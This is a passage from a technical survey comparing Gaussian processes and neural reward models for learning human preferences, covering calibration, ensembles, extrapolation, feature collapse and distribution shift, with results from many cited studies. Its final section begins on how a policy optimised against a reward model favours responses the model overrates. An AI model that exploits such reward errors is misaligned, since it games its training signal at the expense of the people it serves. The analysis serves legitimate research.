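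On 121 classification datasets, this method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel with a fixed M and 79.4% for neural networks. It took 40 minutes in total, while the networks took five hours. But it can learn the wrong features. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of each image, white or black depending on whether the image showed a truck or a plane, the kernel learned to rely on the star. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 100% only because the test images had stars too. A reward model trained this way on data in which people mostly preferred longer responses would presumably learn to give length a large weight.

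In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) applied recursive feature machines to the internal activations of language models to detect hallucinated, toxic, harmful or untruthful text. The table compares recursive feature machines with linear regression, using the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The first two tasks are scored by accuracy and the others by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

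| Task | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Hallucinations in general | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| Harmful requests to agents | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Toxic chat | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Untruthful text | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With all the layers combined, most of these scores improved, and the two methods usually scored within a few points of each other. Pretraining seems to have given many of these concepts their own direction in the activations, so a linear kernel is often nearly enough. However, these tasks had right answers, and an individual's preferences may be less linear than toxicity.

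### One person's preferences

Gaussian processes work well for learning what one person wants from few answers, but recent examples mostly involve machines with a handful of adjustable settings. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to a passenger's comparisons of driving styles. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) does the same for users of powered exoskeletons under changing conditions. It also gets extra comparisons without asking more questions, by pairing settings the user has called acceptable with ones they have called unacceptable.

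For text, researchers have mostly used linear models on features learned in advance. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the features are base reward functions, and the algorithm learns how much weight each user gives to each one. With a Gaussian prior on those weights, each user's reward function would also be a Gaussian process. After making 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred personalized responses to GPT-4o's original ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Some of the changes may have been improvements anyone would like, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference came from tailoring responses to the individual.

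*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) also assumes a linear reward, although its theory extends to kernels. No one seems to have tested a Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel on modern embeddings, fitted to one real user's answers, yet.

### The pretrained network chooses the kernel

With a frozen embedding, the pretrained network determines which responses count as similar. If two responses have the same embedding, no kernel applied to the embeddings can distinguish them. Similarly, a kernel will treat a new kind of response as similar to familiar ones if the network places it among them.

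Near-identical embeddings are a smaller problem than they seem, at least for a linear head. By the earlier arithmetic, if instructions to take two tablets and twelve tablets have a similarity of 0.99, it takes a hundred unanimous answers to overcome it, but those answers can be about a hundred different medicines. The dueling kernel between two comparisons is the inner product of their embedding differences, so if a larger dose always moves the embedding in the same direction, every answer about an overdose helps the head learn the same weight. This only works if pretraining produced a direction specific to excessive doses. If the direction only represents a larger number, the head will also score drinking twelve glasses of water lower than drinking two.

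Developers can check this before they pay for any comparisons. They can write pairs of texts that people would judge very differently from each other, such as safe and dangerous doses of many medicines, and measure how far apart the two embeddings are and whether the difference points in the same direction across pairs. They can then test harmless changes, such as paraphrases or extra spaces, which should move the embedding less or in other directions.

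## Whose confidence can be trusted?

A reward model's confidence can mislead in two ways. Its probabilities may not match how often people choose each response, and it may be just as certain where it has little data as where it has a lot. A model can have one fault without the other. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of comparisons of recipes and none of legal advice. If it predicts that people will prefer the shorter of two legal answers 70% of the time, and they do, its probabilities are right. But a developer couldn't tell from them that the next comparisons should be about law.

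### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of the first fault is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |observed frequency − average probability|.

Here is the calculation for 100 invented comparisons, using the probability that the model gives to the response it favors.

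| Stated probability | Comparisons | People agreed | Observed frequency | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.40 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.07. The model is well calibrated when it states 55%, but overconfident when it states 75% or 95%.

A low ECE can hide large errors. If a model is right 60% of the time about jokes and 90% of the time about math, but has 75% confidence in every answer, the errors cancel when there are equally many questions of each kind. A model that gives 50% to every comparison also has an ECE of zero if each pair is counted in both orders, because the response listed first is then preferred exactly half the time. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with language models' confidence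 in their own reasoning. Methods whose confidence matches average accuracy often can't separate right from wrong answers to a single question.

The log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the actual answer), penalizes both miscalibration and vagueness. A model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

### What a Gaussian process guarantees

A Gaussian process is calibrated on average if the rewards follow its prior, the answers follow its noise model, and the algorithm computes the posterior exactly. Its probability for the next answer is then the true probability given the data, so when it gives an answer a 70% probability, that answer occurs 70% of the time. A neural network with a correct prior over its weights would have the same guarantee, but its exact posterior is far harder to compute.

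The average is over reward functions drawn from the prior, so it guarantees little about any one of them. Suppose a behavior's reward has prior variance 1, and someone rates it once with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is half the rating, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 on either side. Averaged over the prior, the interval contains the true reward exactly 95% of the time, but it does so 99% of the time when the true reward is 0 and only 41% of the time when it is 3.

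### When the length scale is wrong

Suppose rewards follow an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. Someone rates one behavior without noise, and the model predicts the reward of another behavior one unit away.

| Model's length scale | Stated standard deviation | Typical size of the actual error | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 95% |
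| 3 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 54% |

If the length scale is too short, the model learns almost nothing from the rating, but its uncertainty estimates are about right. If the length scale is too long, the model's predictions are slightly worse than the correct model's, but its intervals are far too narrow.

Fitting the length scale to the data doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szábo (2019) studied length scales chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood, using a simplified model whose prior closely resembles an RBF kernel's. They proved that, for a large class of functions rougher than typical draws from that prior, the probability of the posterior's credible region containing the true function goes to zero as data accumulate. The fitted length scale is too long, so the posterior mean is too smooth.

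They also ran simulations with an actual RBF kernel and yes-or-no answers, which resemble comparisons. At the top of a sharp peak, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 29% of the time with 100 answers and 12% with 500. At two other points, the intervals contained the true value 85% to 92% of the time. The failure at the peak is a problem for reward learning, where the peak represents the best behavior.

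Their fix is to shorten the fitted length scale by a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data. With 500 answers, this raised coverage at the peak from 12% to 45% and roughly doubled the width of the intervals. As an alternative, they suggest Matérn kernels, which did better in their tests on numerical data but took much longer to compute.

### When the noise is wrong

A model also has to assume how noisy people's answers are. Suppose two unrelated behaviors have rewards with prior variance 1, and each perceived reward contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. If one person prefers A to B, a second person will agree with probability 67%. A model that assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.5 predicts 80%, and one that assumes 2 predicts 56%.

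Asking many people to compare the same pair would reveal the noise level. Typical datasets for language models contain each pair only once, so a Gaussian process has to estimate the noise from how much answers about similar pairs conflict. But a shorter length scale would explain the same conflicts, because the model would then treat the pairs as less similar. An error in the kernel can therefore cause an error in the noise estimate, and vice versa.

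### The cost of the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation was close to the exact posterior in the earlier example of a single comparison, but it becomes less accurate when the prior allows strong preferences. Suppose again that one person prefers A to B, with units chosen so that the noise in the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the probability that the next person agrees.

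| Prior standard deviation of the gap | Exact | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 73% | 70% |
| 3.2 | 86% | 77% |
| 10 | 96% | 72% |

In the last row, the posterior has a long tail of large gaps, which pulls its mean up to 7.9 while its peak is at 2.4. The approximation is centered on the peak, so the model is underconfident. A long length scale has the opposite effect. The approximation still ranks A above B, so it hurts calibration more than accuracy.

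Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, conclude that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor for comparisons. In their tests, an algorithm that sampled from the exact posterior found good options faster and with less computing time. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) found that expectation propagation also missed the posterior's skew in an example with 45 comparisons among 25 points. The Laplace approximation is still in use, for example in *DT-PBO* (2025).

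### What a network provides by default

Training tends to make a neural reward model's probabilities accurate. If 70% of people prefer A, the expected loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A network that doesn't overfit should therefore be fairly well calibrated on data like its training data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, confirmed this for models trained on up to 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Calibration improved with more data and larger models.

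Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, do worse. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that even leading ones often overestimate the chance that a solution will succeed.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability contains no separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The most common way to add one is to train an ensemble. Suppose five models give A probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, while another five all give 50%. Both ensembles average 50%, so they make the same prediction. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability 0.5 is 0.25, and an ensemble splits it into two parts:

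variance of the answer = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across models.

This is 0.17 + 0.08 for the first ensemble and 0.25 + 0 for the second. The second term in each sum estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

Differences between the raw scores of reward models in an ensemble can overstate their uncertainty. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, so one model might score two responses 1 and 0 while another scores them 101 and 100. The two models agree completely about the preference, but their scores for each response differ by 100. Developers can instead measure how much the models disagree about the gap between the two responses' scores, or penalize average scores far from zero.

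Dropout takes less compute because it needs only one trained network. The network scores the same response several times, each time with different random parts switched off, and the spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate.

A mean-variance head has two outputs, one for the mean of the reward and one for its variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains both on comparisons. In a common version,

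P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s²(A) + s²(B))),

where s²(A) is the predicted variance for A. This variance mainly represents disagreement among people, which more data wouldn't remove. Its size is also partly arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every r and s by 10 changes no prediction, so comparisons can't fix the scale.

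Fang and colleagues solve this by also labeling whether single responses exceed two quality thresholds. If a response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, the mean and standard deviation of its score must both be 1. They took these labels from other reward models or language-model judges, so the scale depends on those models.

### Why ensembles can agree on the same mistake

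Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement shows where it lacks data. They copied a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuned each whole copy on a random half of the comparisons. They then used the ensemble to help choose 4,096 comparisons to label. Neither choosing the comparisons on which the models disagreed most nor Thompson sampling did better than choosing at random.

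The fault could have been in the selection rule, so they tested the ensemble's uncertainty directly. They trained a model on all the human data and generated new answers from its probabilities. This gave them the true probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained network. This may matter because light fine-tuning leaves the tangent kernel nearly unchanged, so every copy generalizes from a judgment to new responses in much the same way. If the pretrained network represents a lethal dose much like a safe one, all 42 copies may agree in rating the lethal dose highly.

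Later ensembles often consist of small heads or small sets of added weights, which take less compute to train, so an ensemble can have more members. Some training methods also penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting point, which keeps the heads different. But heads that use the same frozen embedding still share its errors.

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty has worked better since 2022, though not always. Shen and colleagues and Cercola and colleagues both applied the Laplace approximation to a reward head instead of using an ensemble, and both of their methods beat random selection. PreferenceEKF had one of the lowest calibration errors among the five methods that Zhou and Biyik tested on robot data, but choosing comparisons by uncertainty helped it little.

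### RewardUQ

The broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models is *RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich. They tested four methods:

- 20 small neural networks on one frozen embedding
- eight sets of LoRA weights, each trained with its own reward head
- dropout with 20 random masks, applied to a fine-tuned language model whose probabilities imply a reward
- a linear head with a Gaussian prior and a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel

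The starting networks were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench. They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required.

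Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards, and the researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Their ranking score is

(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right).

For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and makes four of its 20 errors confidently, it scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37.

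The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The starting network mattered more than the method. Both methods that freeze the embedding did much better on Skywork than on general Qwen3 models, where the LoRA and dropout methods beat them. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

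All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 on the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the two that the researchers examined most closely. Most of the smaller model's probabilities were near 50%, which makes a low ECE easy to achieve, and its firm predictions were slightly overconfident. The researchers had also rejected settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so the methods' similar calibration partly results from this selection.

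They also measured the calibration of the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability. As with the ECE, they sorted the bounds into bins and averaged the gaps, but they counted a gap only where a lower bound was above the observed frequency or an upper bound was below it. This error was below 0.01 for the same two models. However, the measure does not penalize wide bounds, so a model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly.

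The bounds also ignore correlations between rewards. To find the largest plausible gap between two responses, the researchers subtract the lower bound for one from the upper bound for the other, which adds the two uncertainties. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the sum is 2, although the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.14. The Bayesian head could compute the gap's standard deviation directly.

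The Bayesian head's success is not evidence that its posterior is correct as it stands. Its intervals were only ±0.5 standard deviations wide, while those of the small-network ensemble and the dropout method were ±2. If the posterior were exactly right, a ±0.5 interval would contain the true reward only 38% of the time. To save computation, the researchers left the weights p(1 − p) out of the matrix H. These weights never exceed 1/4, so in directions where data are plentiful, the stated standard deviation is at most half of what the full formula gives.

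RewardUQ tested no nonlinear kernel, so its results don't cover Gaussian processes with an RBF or Matérn kernel on language-model embeddings. It also trained no policy on the rewards, and left open how well each method would work as a penalty on uncertain rewards. RewardBench marks one response in each pair as correct, so frequencies on it measure how often a model agrees with the benchmark, not what share of people prefer each response.

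### Both kinds of model on the same judgments

No published study seems to compare the ECE of a Gaussian process with that of a modern neural reward model on the same human answers. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that, on classification problems from mechanics, single networks tended to be worse calibrated than Gaussian processes, while ensembles of ten networks were calibrated about as well.

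The closest test on human judgments is *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018). They used crowdsourced comparisons of how convincing 1,052 online arguments were, and tested each model on one side of a debate after training it on the opposite side and on 15 other debates. The neural network was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. The inputs were word embeddings plus about 32,000 linguistic features. Of the two sets of training labels, one had no disagreements and the other had a single worker's answer for each pair.

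| Method | Accuracy, clean labels | Log loss, clean labels | Accuracy, noisy labels | Log loss, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 77% | 0.57 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Support vector machine | 79% | 0.47 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Gaussian process on single arguments | 79% | 0.47 | 77% | 0.50 |
| Gaussian process on pairs | 81% | 0.43 | 73% | 0.53 |

Both Gaussian processes had a lower log loss than the network, but this depended heavily on the features. With word embeddings alone and clean labels, the log loss of the Gaussian process on single arguments rose to 1.12, compared with 0.64 for the BiLSTM. That is much worse than answering 50% every time. Since the model was still right 71% of the time, it must have been very confident in many of its errors. With all the features, fitting the length scales by marginal likelihood raised the Gaussian process's accuracy from 79% to 80%, but also raised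 its log loss from 0.47 to 0.51.

Simpson and Gurevych also report that when the Gaussian process was wrong, its predictions had an average entropy of 2.44, compared with 1.58 for the support vector machine. They conclude that the Gaussian process's probabilities reflect uncertainty better. But the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction can't exceed 1 bit. If the figures are log losses, they support the opposite conclusion, because a higher loss on errors means more confidence in wrong answers.

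The test labels limit the comparison further. Simpson and Gurevych removed conflicting answers from them, so a model that correctly predicted a 70–30 split among readers would have a higher loss than one that gave the majority's choice a 99% probability. The BiLSTM also lacked the pretraining that modern reward models start from.

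## What does each model say about behavior unlike its training data?

Suppose the only training data is a person's rating of −1 for a robot spilling one cup of coffee, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. One Gaussian process has an RBF kernel on the number of cups, with a length scale of one cup, and another has a linear kernel. If both have prior variance 1 at one cup, they make the same prediction for one cup but different predictions for any larger spill.

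| Cups spilled | RBF mean | RBF standard deviation | Linear mean | Linear standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.49 | 0.84 | −1.60 | 0.89 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.99 | −2.40 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −8.00 | 4.47 |

With an RBF or Matérn kernel, the kernel values in the posterior mean k*ᵀβ all approach zero as the new behavior gets farther from the data. The mean therefore returns to the prior mean, which is zero here, and the variance returns to the prior variance. For a ten-cup spill, the model makes the same prediction as it would without any ratings.

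With the linear kernel, the reward per cup after the rating has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, and the model multiplies both by the number of cups. The predicted harm and the uncertainty therefore grow without limit at the same rate, so the probability that a spill is bad is 96% at every size.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input moving in a straight line away from the origin eventually crosses the last boundary, after which the output changes at a constant rate.

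In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of the networks they tested became almost linear a short distance outside the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained over 99% of the variance. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine or square-root functions therefore got them wrong outside that range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also proved that in very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

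Extrapolating in a straight line also leads to extreme confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class toward 100%. The same reasoning applies to a reward model under the Bradley-Terry formula. If one behavior moves away from the training data while the other stays fixed, the difference between their rewards usually grows in proportion to the distance, so the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. A network that had learned a slope of −0.8 per cup would give a 99.97% probability that people prefer no spill to a ten-cup spill. The linear Gaussian process never goes above 96%, because it assigns some probability to the slope being positive. The paper also proves that a classifier built from radial basis functions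 (RBFs) returns to equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixels and words can't. Language models also usually rescale their embeddings to a similar length before the last layer, which limits the maximum reward a linear head can assign.

For realistic inputs, evidence suggests that a neural network's predictions drift toward a constant as the inputs become less like its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern across eight datasets, one of them text. The constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the parts of the network that don't depend on the input largely determined the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool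 the network.

This resembles a Gaussian process returning to its prior mean. Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make networks cautious. They trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that the best constant guess favored abstaining. Training on comparisons can't set the network's default reward this way, because any constant reward predicts 50% for every comparison. Training therefore doesn't determine whether the default is higher or lower than the scores of familiar behavior.

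### When a straight line is right

Some harms keep getting worse beyond the range of the training data. Suppose people rate spills of one, two and three cups at exactly −1, −2 and −3. A Gaussian process with the same RBF kernel predicts −1.85 for four cups, −0.42 for five and 0 for ten, so a robot that maximised this reward would choose to spill ten cups over one.

Subtracting the uncertainty doesn't fix this. Choosing the prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood gives a standard deviation of 1.77, so ten cups scores 0 − 1.77 = −1.77, which is still better than the known scores for two or three cups.

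Adding a linear kernel fixes this. With a prior variance of 1 for both the RBF part and the reward per cup, the prediction for ten cups is −9.0 with a standard deviation of 3.3. The linear part extends the trend beyond the data, while the RBF part allows deviations from a straight line. A designer could instead use minus the number of cups as the prior mean and update it with the data.

A ReLU network can also extrapolate correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples that cover every direction from the origin. In their tests, errors were much larger when one feature never varied or when some features had only one sign. For example, if every spill that people rated landed on a tile floor, the network can't learn how much worse it is to spill coffee on a laptop.

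But the same linear extrapolation is dangerous for painkillers. If people rate one tablet at +1 and two at +2, a linear model predicts +12 for twelve. These ratings contain no evidence that tablets differ from coffee, so that knowledge has to come from the designer, from pretraining or from ratings of larger doses.

### The prior mean as a moral default

A return to zero can favor an unfamiliar act, because a system choosing between acts compares that zero with other scores. Suppose a model predicts, with almost no uncertainty, a reward of −0.3 for a minor harm, returning a library book a day late. Releasing gene-edited mosquitoes is unlike any act that people have rated, so the model gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system that picks the higher mean releases the mosquitoes. One that first subtracts a standard deviation from each mean compares about −0.3 with −1 and returns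 the book late.

The posterior gives a 38% chance that the unknown act is worse than the late book and a 16% chance that its reward is below −1. The system switches from the unknown act to the late book when it subtracts more than 0.3 standard deviations from the expected reward. People's ratings don't determine how many to subtract, since that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

If some familiar act scored +0.3, both rules would choose it. The default therefore matters most when every familiar option is somewhat bad. This can happen in an emergency, which is a bad time to try something unfamiliar. A large variance can also be a reason to ask a person before acting, if there is time.

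If the model is trained on ratings, a designer can make it more cautious by lowering the prior mean to −1. But this also lowers the predicted reward for an unfamiliar act of kindness to −1, so the system would return the book late instead of trying it. If the model is trained only on comparisons, lowering a constant prior mean has no effect, because it lowers every reward by the same amount.

The meaning of a zero reward then depends on which behaviors people compared. Each comparison raises the winner's weight in β by the same amount that it lowers the loser's, so the rewards of the judged behaviors spread out around zero. An unfamiliar behavior therefore gets roughly the reward of an average judged one. If developers collect comparisons only between competent, polite answers, a threat unlike any of them gets about the same reward as an average answer in that set.

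Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward of one behavior, the anchor, at zero. This changes the model's default prediction for behaviors unlike its training data. With their kernel, those behaviors get the same expected reward as the anchor.

| Anchor | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of a distant behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |

An unknown act gets the same score as the anchor, so it is rated as good as the option the person chose if the anchor is A, or the one they rejected if the anchor is B. The person's answer is the same in both cases, so choosing the anchor arbitrarily means making an arbitrary moral assumption. It seems better to choose an anchor with a clear meaning, such as doing nothing, because people can then discuss whether an unknown act deserves the same score.

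### When new behavior looks familiar

A Gaussian process on top of a neural network returns to its prior only if the new behavior's embedding is far from familiar ones. Training does little to preserve differences that don't help the network predict the training answers. Suppose a request differs from all familiar ones by ten length scales in one feature, but the network has shrunk that feature by a factor of 100. The embeddings are then only 0.1 length scales apart, with a similarity of 0.995. After a noise-free rating of the familiar request, the posterior standard deviation for the new one is 0.10 instead of the prior's 1.00.

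*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, known as feature collapse, and proposes limiting how much the network g can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x')‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x'‖.

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one keeps the embedding smooth. The resulting method distinguished photographs of objects and animals from photographs of house numbers better than other methods that run the network only once.

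The best-known method of this kind is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). It suits networks whose layers each add a correction to their input, turning h into h + f(h). Spectral normalization scales down the weights so that f multiplies any distance by at most c. If c is below 1, the whole layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

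*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later version of the work, reports that SNGP is as accurate as an ordinary network but better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), rates SNGP about equal to an ensemble on both measures, while using close to the compute of a single network. But it notes that SNGP misses the uncertainty that arises because very different networks can fit the same data, which an ensemble can detect.

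The guarantee also weakens with depth. With c = 0.5 and 12 layers, distances could shrink by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096 in the worst case. The method also preserves distances between inputs whether or not they matter to people. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" start out close together, and SNGP's distance constraint doesn't push them apart. A network that must preserve every distance also loses some of the advantage of learned features, because it can't discard irrelevant differences.

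### Language reward models on new data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reward models trained on one dataset predict the preferences in another. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B across three helpfulness datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
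| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model's accuracy drops 18.3 points on Anthropic Helpful, partly because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6%, so training on HelpSteer3 instead accounts for 11.6 points of the drop. The average loss from training on a different dataset was 5.2 points across all tested pairs, including ones about harmlessness. The datasets differ in many ways, so the results don't show how much of the loss comes from new topics and how much from different standards. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4.

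Le and colleagues also tried penalising the network for moving its embeddings away from their pretrained values, which in kernel terms keeps more of the pretrained similarity. With training labels from a smaller reward model, the penalty raised the Llama model's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% when it was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. For a Qwen model on the same datasets, the penalty lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%.

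Responses also change as the language models that write them improve. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot for social conversation whose developers repeatedly collected comparisons and retrained its reward models. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of that month's comparisons of replies to fixed prompts, but on only 57.2% of October's. For comparisons made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. A model retrained with October's data reached 72.1% and 64.4% on the October comparisons. Noisy labels lower all these figures. In a separate test with three annotators per pair, reward models agreed with one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, but this rose to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

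Language-model judges have a similar problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Every judge trained on solutions from older, weaker models did worse on solutions from newer, stronger ones, and retraining on the newer solutions raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points. On the older solutions, judges trained on newer solutions did nearly as well as judges trained on older ones, and sometimes better. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

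A reward model can rank pairs of responses accurately and still have large errors in its scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The models gave higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between the amount of text and the score. One response accepted the premise of a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. A Skywork model scored that response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked a better response higher in both languages. With a single cutoff for all languages, the model accepted 23% of the English responses to safety prompts and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

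One possible explanation is that people mostly compare responses in the same language, so a bonus for a whole language cancels out, as in the earlier example of French responses. The network's default for an unfamiliar language can then be generous rather than cautious. Zhou and colleagues found that languages in which the models were more uncertain got higher scores, but uncertainty didn't explain the whole difference. For chat prompts within a single language, responses to which the model assigned lower probability mostly got lower scores. Subtracting an average offset for each language removed about 61% of the gap in acceptance rates, but that requires identifying the language, and a standard tool labeled 44% of mixed English and Hindi prompts as English.

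Reward models also rank responses less accurately on inputs unlike their training data, though the drop is smaller for models that write out their assessments. In *M-RewardBench* (2024), moving from English to other languages reduced the accuracy of these generative models by 3% on average, compared with over 8% for models that output a score directly.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model for summaries in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Translating the responses reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% and raised the expected calibration error from 14.5% to 20.0%. Translating only the prompts had much less effect. They also replaced, inserted and deleted random words. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell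 too, and calibration was better than on the original text. This fits the drift toward a constant that Kang and colleagues found, and suggests that a network's confidence is least reliable for responses only somewhat unlike its training data. However, people may no longer prefer the same summary once most of the words are random.

During RLHF, the policy keeps changing after people have made their comparisons, so it produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a bound on the error of RLHF in which this mismatch is a separate term. Developers can, however, control the prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, and therefore used only prompts from that data. It also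 found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better.

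## Which is harder to exploit when a policy is optimised against it?

Training a policy on a reward model favors the responses that the model scores highest. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose that 100 candidate responses have true rewards from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model's score for each one adds independent noise from the same distribution. The highest of the 100 scores averages 3.55, but the true reward of that response averages only 1.77. The model's errors average zero over all the candidates, but picking the highest score favors responses with positive errors.

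James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and recommended Bayesian estimates as a remedy. A correct posterior mean multiplies each score by

true variance / (true variance + noise variance),

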